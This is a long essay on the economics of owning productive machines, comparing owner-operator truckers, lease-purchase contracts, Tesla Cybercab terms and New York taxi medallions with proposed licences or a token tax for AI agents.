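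Owners also carry risks that company drivers do not. Breakdowns, including the working time lost to them, are the leading cause of failure among owner-operators, according to Overdrive's *Just how high has owner-ops' truck-trailer maintenance cost moved?*. Fuel prices are another risk. Diesel rose from $3.50 a gallon in January 2026 to $5.38 on 23 March, according to Hosted's slides. For a truck that gets 6.5 miles to the gallon, that adds 29 cents a mile, more than a third of the average owner's net income per mile.

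Many contracts include a surcharge to cover a rise in fuel prices, but owners buy the fuel before they receive the surcharge. If the surcharge applies only to loaded miles, they also pay the extra fuel cost of driving empty to the next pickup.

### Buying a truck from the company that assigns the loads

A driver with no savings and poor credit can still get a truck through lease-purchase, a contract to pay for it in instalments, often to the carrier that also assigns the loads. The driver signs one agreement to get the truck from the carrier or a related company for a weekly payment over three to five years, sometimes with the option to buy it at the end for a further lump sum. In a second agreement, the driver agrees to haul freight for the carrier, and in practice hauls for no one else.

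Every week the carrier assigns the loads, calculates the driver's earnings, subtracts the truck payment and other costs, and pays the driver the rest. Suppose the driver gets 65 per cent of the freight revenue.

| | Busy week | Slow week |
|---|---|---|
| Freight revenue | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Driver's 65% | $2,600 | $1,625 |
| Fuel | $1,000 | $650 |
| Truck payment, insurance and repair fund | $1,200 | $1,200 |
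| Left for the driver | $400 | −$225 |

After the slow week, the driver owes the carrier $225, which the carrier deducts from the driver's next pay. The carrier has kept its $875 share of the freight revenue and has a claim to the full truck payment. How busy a week is depends largely on the loads the carrier's own dispatchers assign.

The carrier has less need than an ordinary lender to check whether the driver can pay, because it deducts its money before paying the driver and can lease the truck to somebody else if the driver gives up. Rush and colleagues report that carriers seek out drivers with low credit ratings. At the carrier TransAm, successive drivers of the same truck appear to have paid the same weekly amount even as the truck aged.

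Lease-purchase drivers may have less bargaining power than if they owned nothing. A company driver who dislikes the pay can take a job with another carrier. A lease-purchase driver who does so gives up the truck and the chance to own it, and may leave in debt. That loss lowers the driver's fallback in the wage formula.

In lawsuit testimony, a driver manager at the carrier CRST said that up to half of his drivers might owe the company money on a given payday. After one pay period in which none of them did, he emailed his boss and his boss's boss to celebrate.

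Nassir Truitt was one of TransAm's successful drivers. He completed five leases in a row and brought in about a third more revenue than the average TransAm truck. In 2019 he earned $33,126 after expenses, while the median employee in refrigerated trucking earned about $67,600.

Many drivers had expected far more. At Schneider National, drivers who wanted to lease a truck first met advisers from ATBS, the firm whose averages appear above. According to Rush and colleagues, the advisers' business plans assumed a driver would receive $3,500 a week. That was roughly a Schneider truck's total weekly revenue, and drivers who leased got at most 65 per cent of it, or about $2,267.

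### How many drivers end up with the truck

Congress created the Task Force in a 2021 infrastructure law to examine these arrangements. Some members initially thought lease-purchase could be a useful route to ownership. In January 2025 the members unanimously agreed that Congress should ban the programmes in which a carrier controls a driver's work, pay and debts. Truck loans from independent lenders were outside the Task Force's remit.

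The Task Force estimates that fewer than one driver in a hundred ends up owning the truck, and perhaps only one in a thousand. No agency collects this data, so the Task Force inferred the rates from a few companies.

| Carrier | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Celadon | A vice president estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of drivers completed the programme | He gave the estimate under questioning, after first saying he did not know |
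| Dart Transit | About 34 drivers a year bought their trucks, from a fleet of some 1,500 owner-operators | Dart did not say how many drivers entered its programme |
| TransAm | 4,481 drivers passed through the contractor fleet in about three and a half years | The total includes some drivers who were not in lease-purchase |

TransAm had only 140 to 160 lease-purchase trucks. If nearly all of the 4,481 drivers were in the programme, each truck got a new driver about every six weeks, and very few drivers can have lasted three years. Dart's numbers are less damning, because they would imply a success rate below one in a hundred only if more than 3,400 drivers joined its programme each year, which is more than twice its whole contractor fleet. Celadon did have turnover that high, but Dart's letter doesn't show that Dart did.

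The evidence also comes largely from carriers that drivers had sued. Carriers with better programmes could have sent in their records, but only Dart did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau prepared a separate evidence report after an appeal for examples drew 46 responses, according to Overdrive's *Task force calls for ban on carriers' truck lease-purchase programs*. A success rate of one in a thousand is therefore an extrapolation, but a rate above one in ten would be hard to reconcile with any of the records.

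A trucking executive quoted in Transport Topics' *Task Force Critical of Truck Lease-Purchase Deals* argued that fairly written agreements offer a path to owning a business. The Task Force's second-best proposal, if Congress did not ban lease-purchase, would still allow such agreements. Carriers would have to employ the drivers, pay them separately for their work and for the use of the truck, and deduct no truck costs from their driving pay. Drivers would also get five business days to study the contract at home.

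The Task Force wanted the Department of Labor to audit carriers that wrongly treated drivers as contractors. In May 2025, under the new administration, the department instead told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule that had made it harder to classify workers as contractors. Drivers could still rely on that rule in private lawsuits.

### The port drivers of California

In an earlier example, drivers at California's ports lost trucks they already owned. In 2008 the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach began barring old diesel trucks to reduce air pollution. A new truck cost around $100,000, more than most drivers could borrow. Los Angeles tried to make trucking companies employ their drivers, which would have put the cost on the companies, but the industry sued and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2011. Many companies bought new trucks, leased them to the drivers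 and deducted the payments from their pay.

A *USA Today* investigation in 2017 described drivers who worked very long weeks and took home almost nothing after these deductions. More than a thousand had filed claims, and California officials had sided with the driver in over 97 per cent of the cases they decided. The reason was usually that the company controlled the work so closely that the driver was really an employee. Drivers who were content with their contracts had no reason to file, so the 97 per cent figure does not apply to port drivers in general.

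Some owner-operators at the ports wanted to stay independent. When California's stricter test for contractor status began to apply to trucking in 2022, protesting owner-operators shut down much of the Port of Oakland for several days. Many of them owned their trucks outright and feared that carriers would stop contracting with them.

For a 2016 book on long-haul trucking, the sociologist Steve Viscelli worked as a driver and interviewed more than a hundred others. He concluded that contractors generally worked longer hours than employees for no better pay, and that carriers recruited them by presenting a truck as a small business. Viscelli later sat on the Task Force and wrote an expert report in the Celadon lawsuit, so the Task Force's findings are not independent of his fieldwork.

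### Good years and customers of one's own

Owning a truck can pay very well when trucks are scarce. In 2021, Americans were buying far more goods than usual, and carriers could not find enough drivers. Hosted gives the annual incomes of ATBS's most successful clients, scaled up from the last quarter of each year.

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | $133,444 | $188,960 | $154,650 | $166,431 |
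| Top tenth | $195,183 | $276,962 | $236,002 | $263,527 |

The top third earned 42 per cent more in late 2021 than in late 2018, then lost about three-fifths of the gain over the next two years. These figures may include owners with several trucks or a second driver. The top third is also selected anew each year, so an owner who did well in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023 drops out of the figures.

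During the boom, truckers earned a scarcity rent like the one owners of AI chips earned in 2026, and it ended in much the same way. High rates attracted tens of thousands of new trucking businesses while demand for goods cooled. On the spot market, where truckers take loads one at a time, the average rate for an ordinary trailer fell from above $3 a mile in early 2022 to a little over $2 by the spring of 2023.

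Used trucks had also become much more expensive during the boom. Drivers who already owned one in 2020 earned the high freight rates with a truck they had bought cheaply, while those who bought in early 2022 had to cover payments based on boom prices with the lower freight rates of 2023.

By 2026 the market was improving again. Overdrive's *Owner-op income up, with 'capacity-driven' trucking recovery ongoing, fuel-cost wildcard* reported that ATBS expected the recovery to last through the year, partly because the government was removing some drivers from the road. Owners would again gain from a shortage that was outside their control.

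In 2025, drivers with their own authority, who don't depend on a carrier, took in $181,341 on average, about $14,000 more than ATBS's overall average. Their net income was $74,025, only $2,200 more than average, because most of the extra revenue went to higher costs, including about $3,700 more for maintenance.

An owner with authority may still have no regular customers, though. An owner who takes whatever the brokers offer competes with every other truck in the area. A furniture maker that has trusted the same driver with its deliveries for ten years would lose something if the driver left, so that driver can ask for more. ATBS doesn't separate the two groups, so its figures can't show how much a loyal customer is worth.

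Specialised work earned a large premium. Owners who hauled liquids in tankers averaged $119,505 while driving fewer miles than any other group. The work requires an extra qualification on the driver's licence and experience with a load that shifts as the truck brakes, so a carrier cannot replace a tanker driver with any truck owner.

### Cars that were meant to earn money for their owners

An owner-operator still has to drive, so the closest test of owning a machine that works by itself is the privately owned robotaxi, which earns fares without a driver. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2016 that owners would be able to add their cars to a Tesla fleet by tapping a button, and that the fares might exceed the payments on the car. In 2019 he suggested that a car could make about $30,000 a year and said he expected a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla would take 25 to 30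 per cent of the fares.

Owners were still waiting at the beginning of December 2026. Tesla ran robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's annual meeting. Musk said at the meeting that Tesla would sell a small number of Cybercabs that month. The Cybercab is a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel.

In October, the head of Tesla's AI work said that customers' cars would begin to drive themselves unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The cars would do this as part of a fleet that Tesla manages, and only where its robotaxis already operate. Tesla had not yet announced what owners would earn or who would insure the cars (Mehrotra 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*).

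Private cars could join Tesla's robotaxi fleet sooner. On 20 November Tesla revised its instructions for emergency crews and removed a sentence stating that it owned and operated every robotaxi. IT之家's *特斯拉更新Robotaxi应急方案* (2026) connected the change with a remark by Musk that private cars might join as early as December. But Tesla has been missing its deadlines for this promise for a decade.

The Cybercab's sales terms give a better idea of an owner's position. The car costs $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, estimates the total over ten years at about $65,600. The car drives only within zones that Tesla can redraw. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, found that the sales agreement bars owners from using it for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorization.

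If Cybercab owners sell the car without permission, they owe Tesla at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. They also have to insure it, although Tesla's software does all the driving. 钛媒体's *特斯拉Cybercab个人购车设使用限制，且暂禁商业用途* adds that the terms bar owners from connecting the car to Tesla's own taxi network until Tesla allows it.

Some of these limits may be temporary. Tesla employees rescue stuck cars by remote control, and the software that would let owners do it is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla is still working out how to run these cars safely, so it has reason to be careful about lending and resale. But even if it relaxes the other terms, it will still control access to passengers, the fares and the software.

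### What Tesla could charge a robotaxi owner

Suppose a Cybercab brings in $40,000 a year in fares and Tesla keeps 30 per cent, leaving the owner $28,000. The subscription costs $3,588, and charging, cleaning and insurance might cost another $12,000. If the car loses a fifth of its value in the first year and interest is 8 per cent, depreciation and interest add about $8,400. After these costs, the owner has about $4,000 left.

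If Tesla raised its commission to 40 per cent, the owner would lose that $4,000 but would still keep the car working, because the $8,400 is gone whether the car works or not. Accepting rides would remain better than leaving the car idle until Tesla's share reached about 61 per cent, when fares would no longer cover the subscription and running costs. The Cybercab's owner has nowhere else to take the car, whereas an owner-operator whose carrier cut rates that sharply could take the truck to another carrier.

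This is the hold-up problem from Hart's example of the power plant beside the coal mine. Tesla would have some reason to hold back, since nobody would buy a Cybercab to earn fares after watching earlier owners lose money. But that reason applies only if Tesla wants to sell to more such owners, and it may not. Musk said on the October earnings call that "the vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned" (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*).

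In September, Tesla also began asking companies whether they wanted to buy fleets of Cybercabs or provide services such as charging, while the owners it had promised an income were still excluded, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*.

Older self-driving cars can also need new hardware to do what their owners paid for, while a truck of the same age can still haul freight. Many Tesla owners paid thousands of dollars for "Full Self-Driving" on cars with a computer called HW3, which Musk admitted in 2025 would need replacing. Tesla passed over a popular shareholder question about those upgrades at its October 2026 earnings call (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

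### Why companies own the taxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, never offered individuals a share of the work. It runs its own fleet, which had more than 2,000 cars by late 2025. In most of its cities it sets the fares and takes bookings through its own app, and it hires other companies to clean, charge and park the cars. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber. Uber has some bargaining power there because it brings millions of customers, even though it doesn't own the cars or the software.

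Hogan gives practical reasons for a dedicated fleet. Somebody has to charge, clean and repair the cars and send them where passengers are waiting. A depot that looks after 200 taxis can do this more cheaply than 200 households. When few people want a ride, the operator can also choose which cars stay idle. An operator with its own cars would be tempted to keep those busy and leave the private ones parked, unless its contracts prevented this.

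Private owners could still be useful at peak times. A city may need twice as many taxis on a Friday evening as on a Tuesday morning, and a company that bought enough for Friday would have half of them standing idle for much of the week. Households already own cars that stand idle most of the time, so the extra cost of using them is low. If Tesla opens its network, owners may earn most at these peak times. But every owner in the city would have a car available on the same Friday, which would limit what any of them could charge.

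### Trucks that drive themselves

In driverless trucking, the usual plan is for a carrier to own the truck and license the driving system. Aurora, an American developer that began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, ran the early service itself but plans for carriers to buy equipped trucks from manufacturers and pay Aurora by the mile. Kodiak, a competitor, supplies its system to Atlas Energy Solutions, which owns the trucks and uses them to haul sand to oil wells in Texas and New Mexico. Atlas also controls the freight, so it keeps the savings if the system costs less than a driver.

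An owner-operator could in principle buy a self-driving truck and stay at home. In 2024 Aurora and Uber Freight, which matches shippers with truckers, announced a plan to reserve driverless miles for carriers on Uber Freight's network, including small ones. That could give an individual access to the technology, which is the first obstacle.

A self-driving truck would earn its owner only the normal return on a truck, whether or not Aurora had close competitors. At the 2024 rates, an employed driver costs about 97 cents a mile. If Aurora had no close competitor and charged 90 cents, an owner would save only 7 cents a mile, and competition would soon force truck owners to pass most of that on to shippers. If several companies offered equally good systems for 20 cents, freight rates would fall further, and shippers would save most of the difference.

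The accounts for 2025 suggest that owning a truck, apart from driving it, might bring in little income. The average owner-operator netted about 76 cents a mile, slightly less than the 78 cents that a company driver earned in wages. Nearly all of the owner-operator's income was payment for driving, which the owner loses once the truck no longer needs a driver.

### How an agent differs from a truck

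A truck gives its owner some advantages that an agent would not. It is harder to replace at short notice, and it works with any carrier's trailers. An agent that runs on a licensed model depends on its supplier, much as a Cybercab depends on Tesla. A bookkeeper who runs a downloaded model on her own machine is closer to the owner-operator because she is less dependent on a supplier.

In other ways she is better off than the trucker. Her agent costs very little to set up, so she doesn't have to borrow $100,000 from the company that gives her work, and without that debt she can leave a bad client at the end of the month. She would lose this advantage if a platform lent workers the money for an expensive agent, assigned them jobs and deducted the repayments from their earnings, as carriers do with lease-purchase. The Task Force's proposal to keep pay for work separate from payments for the machine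 would apply equally well to such a platform.

A bookkeeper's greatest advantage over an owner-operator trucker is that her AI agent can serve many clients at once. A truck carries one load at a time, and an owner-operator who leases it to a carrier gets all of that work from one company and loses the income if the carrier stops calling. A bookkeeper with twelve clients of her own loses a twelfth of her revenue when one leaves, so she can afford to refuse a bad offer. But if all twelve come through a single marketplace, the marketplace can cut her off from all of them on the same day.

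## Taxi medallions and licences that reserve AI work for individuals

Owning a robot or an AI agent earns little when anyone can put another one to work. A government could change that by limiting how many may work and giving the permits to individuals. New York has limited its taxis this way since 1937. The city's permits, called medallions, once sold for more than $1 million each, and many owners later went bankrupt.

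### A licence for every agent

The proposal for robot operation licences comes from an online essay on 2050.earth and is not a worked-out policy. Each person would get a fixed number of licences, five in the essay's example, which they could rent out but not sell. Companies would get none. Someone who runs a self-driving car and a cleaning robot would use two licences and could rent out the other three on an exchange. A company that wanted 1,000 robots in a factory would have to rent 1,000 licences, and might pay extra to secure them for ten years. The rule would also apply to software that works without direct human input, so it would cover AI agents.

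Under the online proposal, firms would pay individuals directly. Two similar academic proposals would send the money through the government. One is the permit auction that Growiec and colleagues discuss. The other is a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models, and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for research on it.

The rent firms would pay for a licence depends on their alternatives. If one more agent is worth $20,000 a year to firms and costs $5,000 to run, firms will bid the rent for a scarce licence up to about $15,000. But if an unlicensed or foreign agent can do the same job for $7,000, no firm will pay more than that for a licensed agent and its licence together, so the licence rents for at most $2,000, even though the agent's work is still worth $20,000.

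A single licence holder would have no more bargaining power than the owner of a standard robot. If she refused to rent out her licence, the firm would rent somebody else's at the same price. But the limit on licences would raise wages for people who still have jobs. In the earlier wage example, the worker earned only $45,000 because the firm could use an agent instead and have $50,000 left. If the firm had to pay $15,000 for a licence to use the agent, it would have only $35,000 left, and the wage would rise to $52,500.

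The worker would get this extra $7,500 no matter who owned the licence, and could earn another $15,000 by renting out a licence of her own. If licences rented for only $2,000, the wage would be $46,000. A limit on agents can therefore give workers both income and bargaining power, as long as firms cannot evade the limit.

### How New York made taxis scarce

In the 1930s, at least 16,900 taxis competed for passengers in New York. The city's aldermen blamed the surplus for low earnings and crowded streets, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel of officials, lenders, academics and taxi owners. In 1937 the aldermen let existing owners keep their licences and capped the total at 13,595. Some owners let their licences lapse, and by the 1940s only 11,787 remained. The number stayed there until 1996, despite Mayor Ed Koch's attempt to add more in 1985.

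Unlike the proposed robot licences, medallions were transferable. The law reserved 42 per cent of them for people who owned just one, and companies held the rest in groups of two or more. By the 1970s most medallions belonged to individuals who drove their own taxis or to fleets that leased taxis to drivers by the shift. Passive investors also bought medallions and usually hired a management company to lease them out.

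A driver who leases pays a fixed amount and keeps the fares. When medallions are scarce, their owners can charge more, so the income from scarcity goes to them rather than to the drivers. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that most of New York's roughly 13,000 yellow-taxi drivers still lease. In 2022 the Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city's regulator, raised the price of the average ride by 23 per cent. Weekly lease payments have since risen by 32 per cent. Part of that rise probably covers more expensive cars and insurance, but drivers kept less of the fare increase than passengers might think. The average driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax.

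The robot licence would reverse these roles by having companies rent licences from individuals. Whether individuals would remain the owners depends on the rules for selling and borrowing, which did much of the damage in New York.

### Prices above $1 million

A medallion cost about $2,500 shortly after the Second World War, and the price reached $100,000 in 1985. The highest bid for an individual medallion at the city's September 1997 auction was $233,210. Prices first passed $1 million in 2011. In early 2014, individual medallions averaged $863,742 at auction, and company medallions, sold in pairs, averaged about $1.16 million each.

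Few drivers could pay such prices in cash. The Taxi Medallion Task Force describes a typical loan as lasting three or four years at 3 to 4 per cent interest, with monthly payments set as if the borrower had 25 to 30 years to repay. The rest was due at the end in one large "balloon" payment. On a $500,000 loan at 4 per cent with a 25-year schedule, a driver would pay about $2,640 a month. After three years, the driver would have paid $95,000 and would still owe about $463,000.

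Hardly any owners could pay that or expected to. While prices were rising, lenders replaced the old loan with a new one, and many owners borrowed more each time. Of 457 owner-drivers who answered a survey by the commission, 85 per cent had borrowed against their medallions for other purposes, such as a family home or a child's education. A licence that its owner can borrow against can therefore help a family a lot, as long as its price holds.

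Some loans required only interest, and on those terms the same $2,640 a month would support a debt of about $792,000. So an owner-driver could bid nearly 60 per cent more for a medallion without earning more in fares, as long as someone would later refinance the loan or buy the medallion.

The city encouraged people to buy medallions, and made more than $855 million between 2002 and 2014 from selling them and taxing transfers. One pamphlet for a 2014 auction charted past prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market". Three years earlier, an analyst at the commission had warned in an internal memo that medallions were selling for more than they were worth.

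Buyers at these prices had already paid for the scarcity, so the gain went to earlier owners and to the city. A household that bought a robot at a price raised by a shortage would be in the same position as those buyers.

### The cars that needed no medallion

A medallion gave its owner the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed a taxi on the street in central Manhattan and at the airports. That right did not cover rides booked in advance. For decades this mattered little, because someone already on the street was unlikely to telephone for a car.

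Uber arrived in about 2012, followed by Lyft and others. A passenger could now book a car from the pavement and get in a few minutes later. Many of the app companies operated under an existing licence for "black cars", which had mostly served business clients. The city did not limit the number of vehicles under that licence. By March 2018 it had about 130,000 licensed for-hire vehicles besides the taxis, and the commission was licensing 2,000 new ones a month.

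Taxis made an average of 485,000 trips a day in 2014 and about 296,000 in early 2018, when the app companies were making 600,000 a day. Between September 2013 and September 2019, daily fares per taxi fell by 52 per cent to $225, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force's data page. In March 2017 one medallion sold for $241,000, a price that CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* attributed to ride-hailing. By November 2019 the average medallion price was $164,518.

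The law protected the medallion's exclusive right throughout this decline. App cars were the equivalent of the $7,000 unlicensed agent, and they reduced what a medallion could earn even though the number of medallions stayed the same.

### Competition or bad loans?

Matthew Daus, a taxi-industry lawyer and former head of the commission, called the crisis "primarily the result of Uber's exponential growth" (quoted in Windels Marx, *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report!*, 2020). A 2019 *New York Times* investigation put much more weight on lending; in City & State's (2020) summary, predatory loans contributed to both the rise and the collapse. Mohammed Hoque, a driver in the investigation, was earning about $30,000 a year in 2014 when he bought a medallion and signed a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million.

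The size of the crash does not settle whether a bubble contributed to it, because competition alone could have caused a fall this large. Individual medallions lost about four-fifths of their 2014 auction price by late 2019, while fares per taxi only halved. Medallion prices can fall by a larger share than fares because a taxi has costs that do not fall with its fares. If a taxi took in $469 a day and the car, fuel and driver cost $300, the medallion's owner would have $169 left, but if it took in $225, the owner would have nothing left.

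Before the app companies arrived, the price of a company medallion rose from at most about $286,000 at the September 1997 auction to an average of almost $750,000 in August 2009. Cheaper credit can justify part of such a rise. A permanent income of $40,000 a year is worth $500,000 to an investor who wants an 8 per cent return and $1 million to one who accepts 4 per cent. Some assessments at the time also supported the prices. But federal inspectors later found that three failed credit unions that had specialised in medallions had often lent against inflated market prices instead of checking whether the borrower could repay. The failures cost the federal insurance fund an estimated $765.5 million.

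Medallion prices fell far below their level before the boom, which suggests that loose lending was not the only problem. The average sale price in 2025 was $106,860, according to Marblegate Capital Corporation's *Form 10-K*, less than half the top bid in 1997 even before adjusting for inflation. Competition from app cars evidently destroyed much of the medallion's earning power, though prices are also low because few lenders will finance a purchase. In Philadelphia, where taxis also compete with app cars, medallions were selling for $15,000 in September 2025, according to the Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September 2025* (2025).

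Competition would have cut owners' earnings even if they had owned their medallions outright, but owners went bankrupt because they also had loans to repay. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the drivers' union, estimated in early 2020 that about 3,000 drivers owed more than their medallions were worth, with an average debt of about $600,000, according to iNFOnews' *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*. By then more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy, and foreclosures accounted for 66 per cent of the medallions that changed hands in 2019.

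### Relief, and who owns the medallions now

The city announced a relief programme in March 2021 and agreed to a more generous version that November, after drivers went on hunger strike. Under the improved terms, participating lenders cut large loans to $200,000, and a city grant of $30,000 brought them down to $170,000. Borrowers repay that over 25 years at 7.3 per cent interest, or about $1,230 a month, with no lump sum due at the end. Their homes are no longer at risk because the medallion is the only security. The city set aside $65 million for grants and $50 million for a fund that covers missed payments.

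Marblegate, an investment company that bought medallion loans at a discount, forgave about $237 million on 1,544 medallions, or roughly $153,000 each. Yet at the end of 2025, payments were overdue on about 29 per cent of the medallions securing its relief loans. Many owners either could not afford even a $170,000 debt or had little reason to keep paying it for a medallion worth $105,000.

The relief did not reach every medallion owner. In *The Real Economics of an NYC Taxi Medallion in 2025* (AutoMarketplace, 2025), Harvir Singh explained that he and his father leased a taxi from 2017 for about $1,000 a week, then bought a medallion in 2019 for $220,000 with 5 per cent down. Payments on the medallion were about $1,100 a month, though they also had to run their own car. They kept up their payments but could not get relief because their lender and the city disagreed about how much debt to forgive.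 When the balloon payment fell due in 2024, they refinanced at 9 per cent interest, up from 5, with another balloon payment due two years later.

Marblegate now owns about 2,147 medallions, most of which it acquired when borrowers defaulted. Including the medallions that secure its loans, it has an interest in 29 per cent of the city's supply. Its managed fleet had only about 917 taxis at the end of 2025. An owner of that size could gain by keeping licences idle to push up lease payments, but Marblegate attributes its fleet's slow growth to shortages of vehicles and drivers. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reports that 2,971 medallions were in storage across the city in late 2025. That was more than a fifth of the total, so the legal limit on medallions was no longer restricting the number of taxis on the streets.

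### A virtual medallion for Uber drivers

Taxi drivers usually pay a fixed lease, while Uber takes a percentage of each fare. To compare the two arrangements, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021), in *Uber versus Taxi*, offered random samples of Uber drivers in Boston a "virtual medallion", a lease that let them pay a fixed sum instead of Uber's commission. Some offers also added a bonus on top of the full fare.

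Whether such a lease pays depends on how much somebody drives. With a commission of 25 per cent and a lease of $100 a week, the choice would look like this:

| Weekly fares | Driver keeps with commission | Driver keeps with lease |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $150 | $100 |
| $400 | $300 | $300 |
| $800 | $600 | $700 |

When drivers' hourly earnings temporarily rose by 10 per cent, they worked about 12 per cent more. Under the terms in the table, removing the commission raises what a driver keeps from each fare by a third, enough to increase driving by about 40 per cent. Some drivers slightly below the $400 threshold would therefore pass it once they had the lease.

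Even so, many drivers who would have earned more with the lease turned it down, which Angrist calls "lease aversion" in his 2024 lecture slides. A bad week or a sick child could leave a driver without enough fares to cover the lease, whereas a driver on commission owes nothing when staying at home. Angrist and colleagues conclude that drivers gain considerably from being able to work without a lease. Hall worked for Uber, which had an obvious interest in that result, but the drivers' choices are hard to dismiss because the offers were assigned at random. However, these drivers had already chosen Uber's flexible terms, so people who drive taxis full time might value a lease more.

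Many workers thus value the right to keep all their fares at less than the extra money it would bring them, if they must pay for it in advance. A free licence would avoid that problem, because the bookkeeper could run her agent without first earning a week's rent. If she rented out a spare licence for a fixed fee, the firm renting it would bear the risk of a slow week. But if her business grew to need ten agents, she would have to rent licences like any company, and she might turn down work that would have covered the rent.

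### Equal licences that nobody can sell

A rule that gives everyone the same number of licences and forbids their sale would prevent much of what went wrong in New York. People would not need to borrow $500,000 to get a licence, lenders could not seize it, and no investor could end up owning 2,147 of them. If the rent from licences collapsed, people would lose that income but would not be left with a loan to repay.

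Long rentals could bring some of these dangers back. The proposal predicts that firms will want to rent licences for ten years, and it welcomes funds that pool and invest them. At an 8 per cent discount rate, a ten-year rental at $15,000 a year is worth about $100,000 today. A company could offer that sum up front, or $60,000 to someone behind on their rent. The holder would still own the licence but would receive no more income from it until the ten years were over. One reader of the proposal also predicted a black market and pools that accumulate other people's licences. A one-year limit on rentals and a ban on advance payments would help, but would make it harder for firms to plan a factory.

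Protections can also disappear when owners themselves want to escape them. New York had long required many individual owners to drive their taxis for a minimum time each year. In 2016 the commission dropped the rule, and in 2017 the city council allowed individuals to sell their medallions to companies. Both changes were meant to help struggling owners find buyers. In January 2018, hedge funds were among the bidders at a medallion auction, according to *The new normal for taxi medallion prices* (Flamm, 2018). Holders of AI licences who needed cash might demand similar changes from a government, especially if the rent from those licences had just fallen.

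### Counting agents and keeping the work at home

A taxi inspector can see whether a car has a medallion, but AI agents are much harder to count because one program can answer a thousand customers at once. A company that needed a licence for each program would combine its agents into as few programs as possible. The proposal defines a robot as any machine or software that achieves something without direct human input, which could include a spam filter.

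Licences could instead cover a fixed amount of computation, but developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If the computation needed for a set of accounts fell by half, each licence would permit twice as much bookkeeping, even though nobody had voted to raise the limit. Irwin and colleagues prefer to count tokens for this reason. They admit that tokens are not a standard unit either, since the same sentence can take a different number of tokens in another model or language, and that a supplier can misreport how many it used.

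They want cloud companies to keep independent records that tax inspectors could check. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines would leave no such record, so they suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Neither is ready. A token tax could still raise money if some firms evaded it, but evading a licence system would reduce every licence holder's rent, because firms could use hidden agents instead of licensed ones.

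Licences are also harder to enforce for AI agents than for taxis because the work can be done abroad. A taxi ride from Penn Station has to take place in New York, but an agent that does a New York firm's accounts can run in Dublin. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI use where the customer is, so moving the data centre would not avoid the tax. A licence scheme could likewise require a licence for any agent that serves a domestic customer. But the firm could still hire a foreign accounting company and import the finished accounts. To stop that, the government would have to check how foreign suppliers produced everything they sold, and other countries might retaliate, as the United States threatened to do with tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

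The token tax also avoids part of this problem by exempting services that businesses sell to each other. Robot licences could not include this exemption, because their purpose is to make firms pay for using agents.

### Who would defend the limit

Taxi owners defended the limit on taxi numbers for nearly sixty years, but app-based competitors then avoided it. The mayor and the city council tried to cap app-based cars in 2015, when there were about 60,000 for-hire vehicles, but succeeded only in 2018, after the number had roughly doubled. Even a government that wants to protect a licence may therefore act only after the licence has lost much of its value.

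Companies that want more machines also have money to spend on lobbying. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). Most of it went through a group campaigning on car insurance, and the companies did not get everything they wanted. Popa (2026) reported in *New York City has defeated Waymo* that the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions were still keeping Waymo's robotaxis out of the city in June.

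Legislation proposed in New York in January 2025 would require a ride-hailing company's self-driving cars to hold medallions and have a human driver at all times, according to Marblegate's filing. Marblegate thinks such a law could make medallions much more valuable. If so, Marblegate would gain more than any driver, because the medallions already belong to whoever bought or repossessed them. A scheme to give everyone an equal licence would have to issue the licences before the machines arrived.

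If every voter held an equal licence, they would all have a reason to defend the limit, whereas only a tiny fraction of New York's voters can own one of its 13,587 taxi medallions. A licence that paid $15,000 a year would be about as hard to take away as a state pension. But voters would also pay higher prices because of the limit, and few would passionately defend a licence that paid $200 a year.

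### What the limit would cost customers

The scarcity of taxis cost New Yorkers money and left them with long waits. In 2014, 90 per cent of taxi trips began in Manhattan, and taxis rarely served the other boroughs. By early 2018, taxis and the app companies were making nearly 900,000 trips a day, up from 485,000 by taxis alone four years earlier. This comparison overstates the demand that the taxi limit had left unmet, because investors were subsidising many of the app rides and some passengers had previously used other car services. Still, so many additional trips are hard to explain if taxis had been meeting demand.

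A limit on taxis at least reduces traffic. An additional software agent does not block a street, so keeping useful agents idle has less to recommend it. What it would cost depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose that without a limit firms would use eight agents for every person in the country. The most useful would be worth almost $25,000 a year, the least useful would just cover its $5,000 running cost, and the rest would be spread evenly between them. These are the yearly amounts per person:

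| Licences per person | Rent per licence | Licence income | Left for firms and their customers | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no shortage) | $0 | $0 | $80,000 | $0 |
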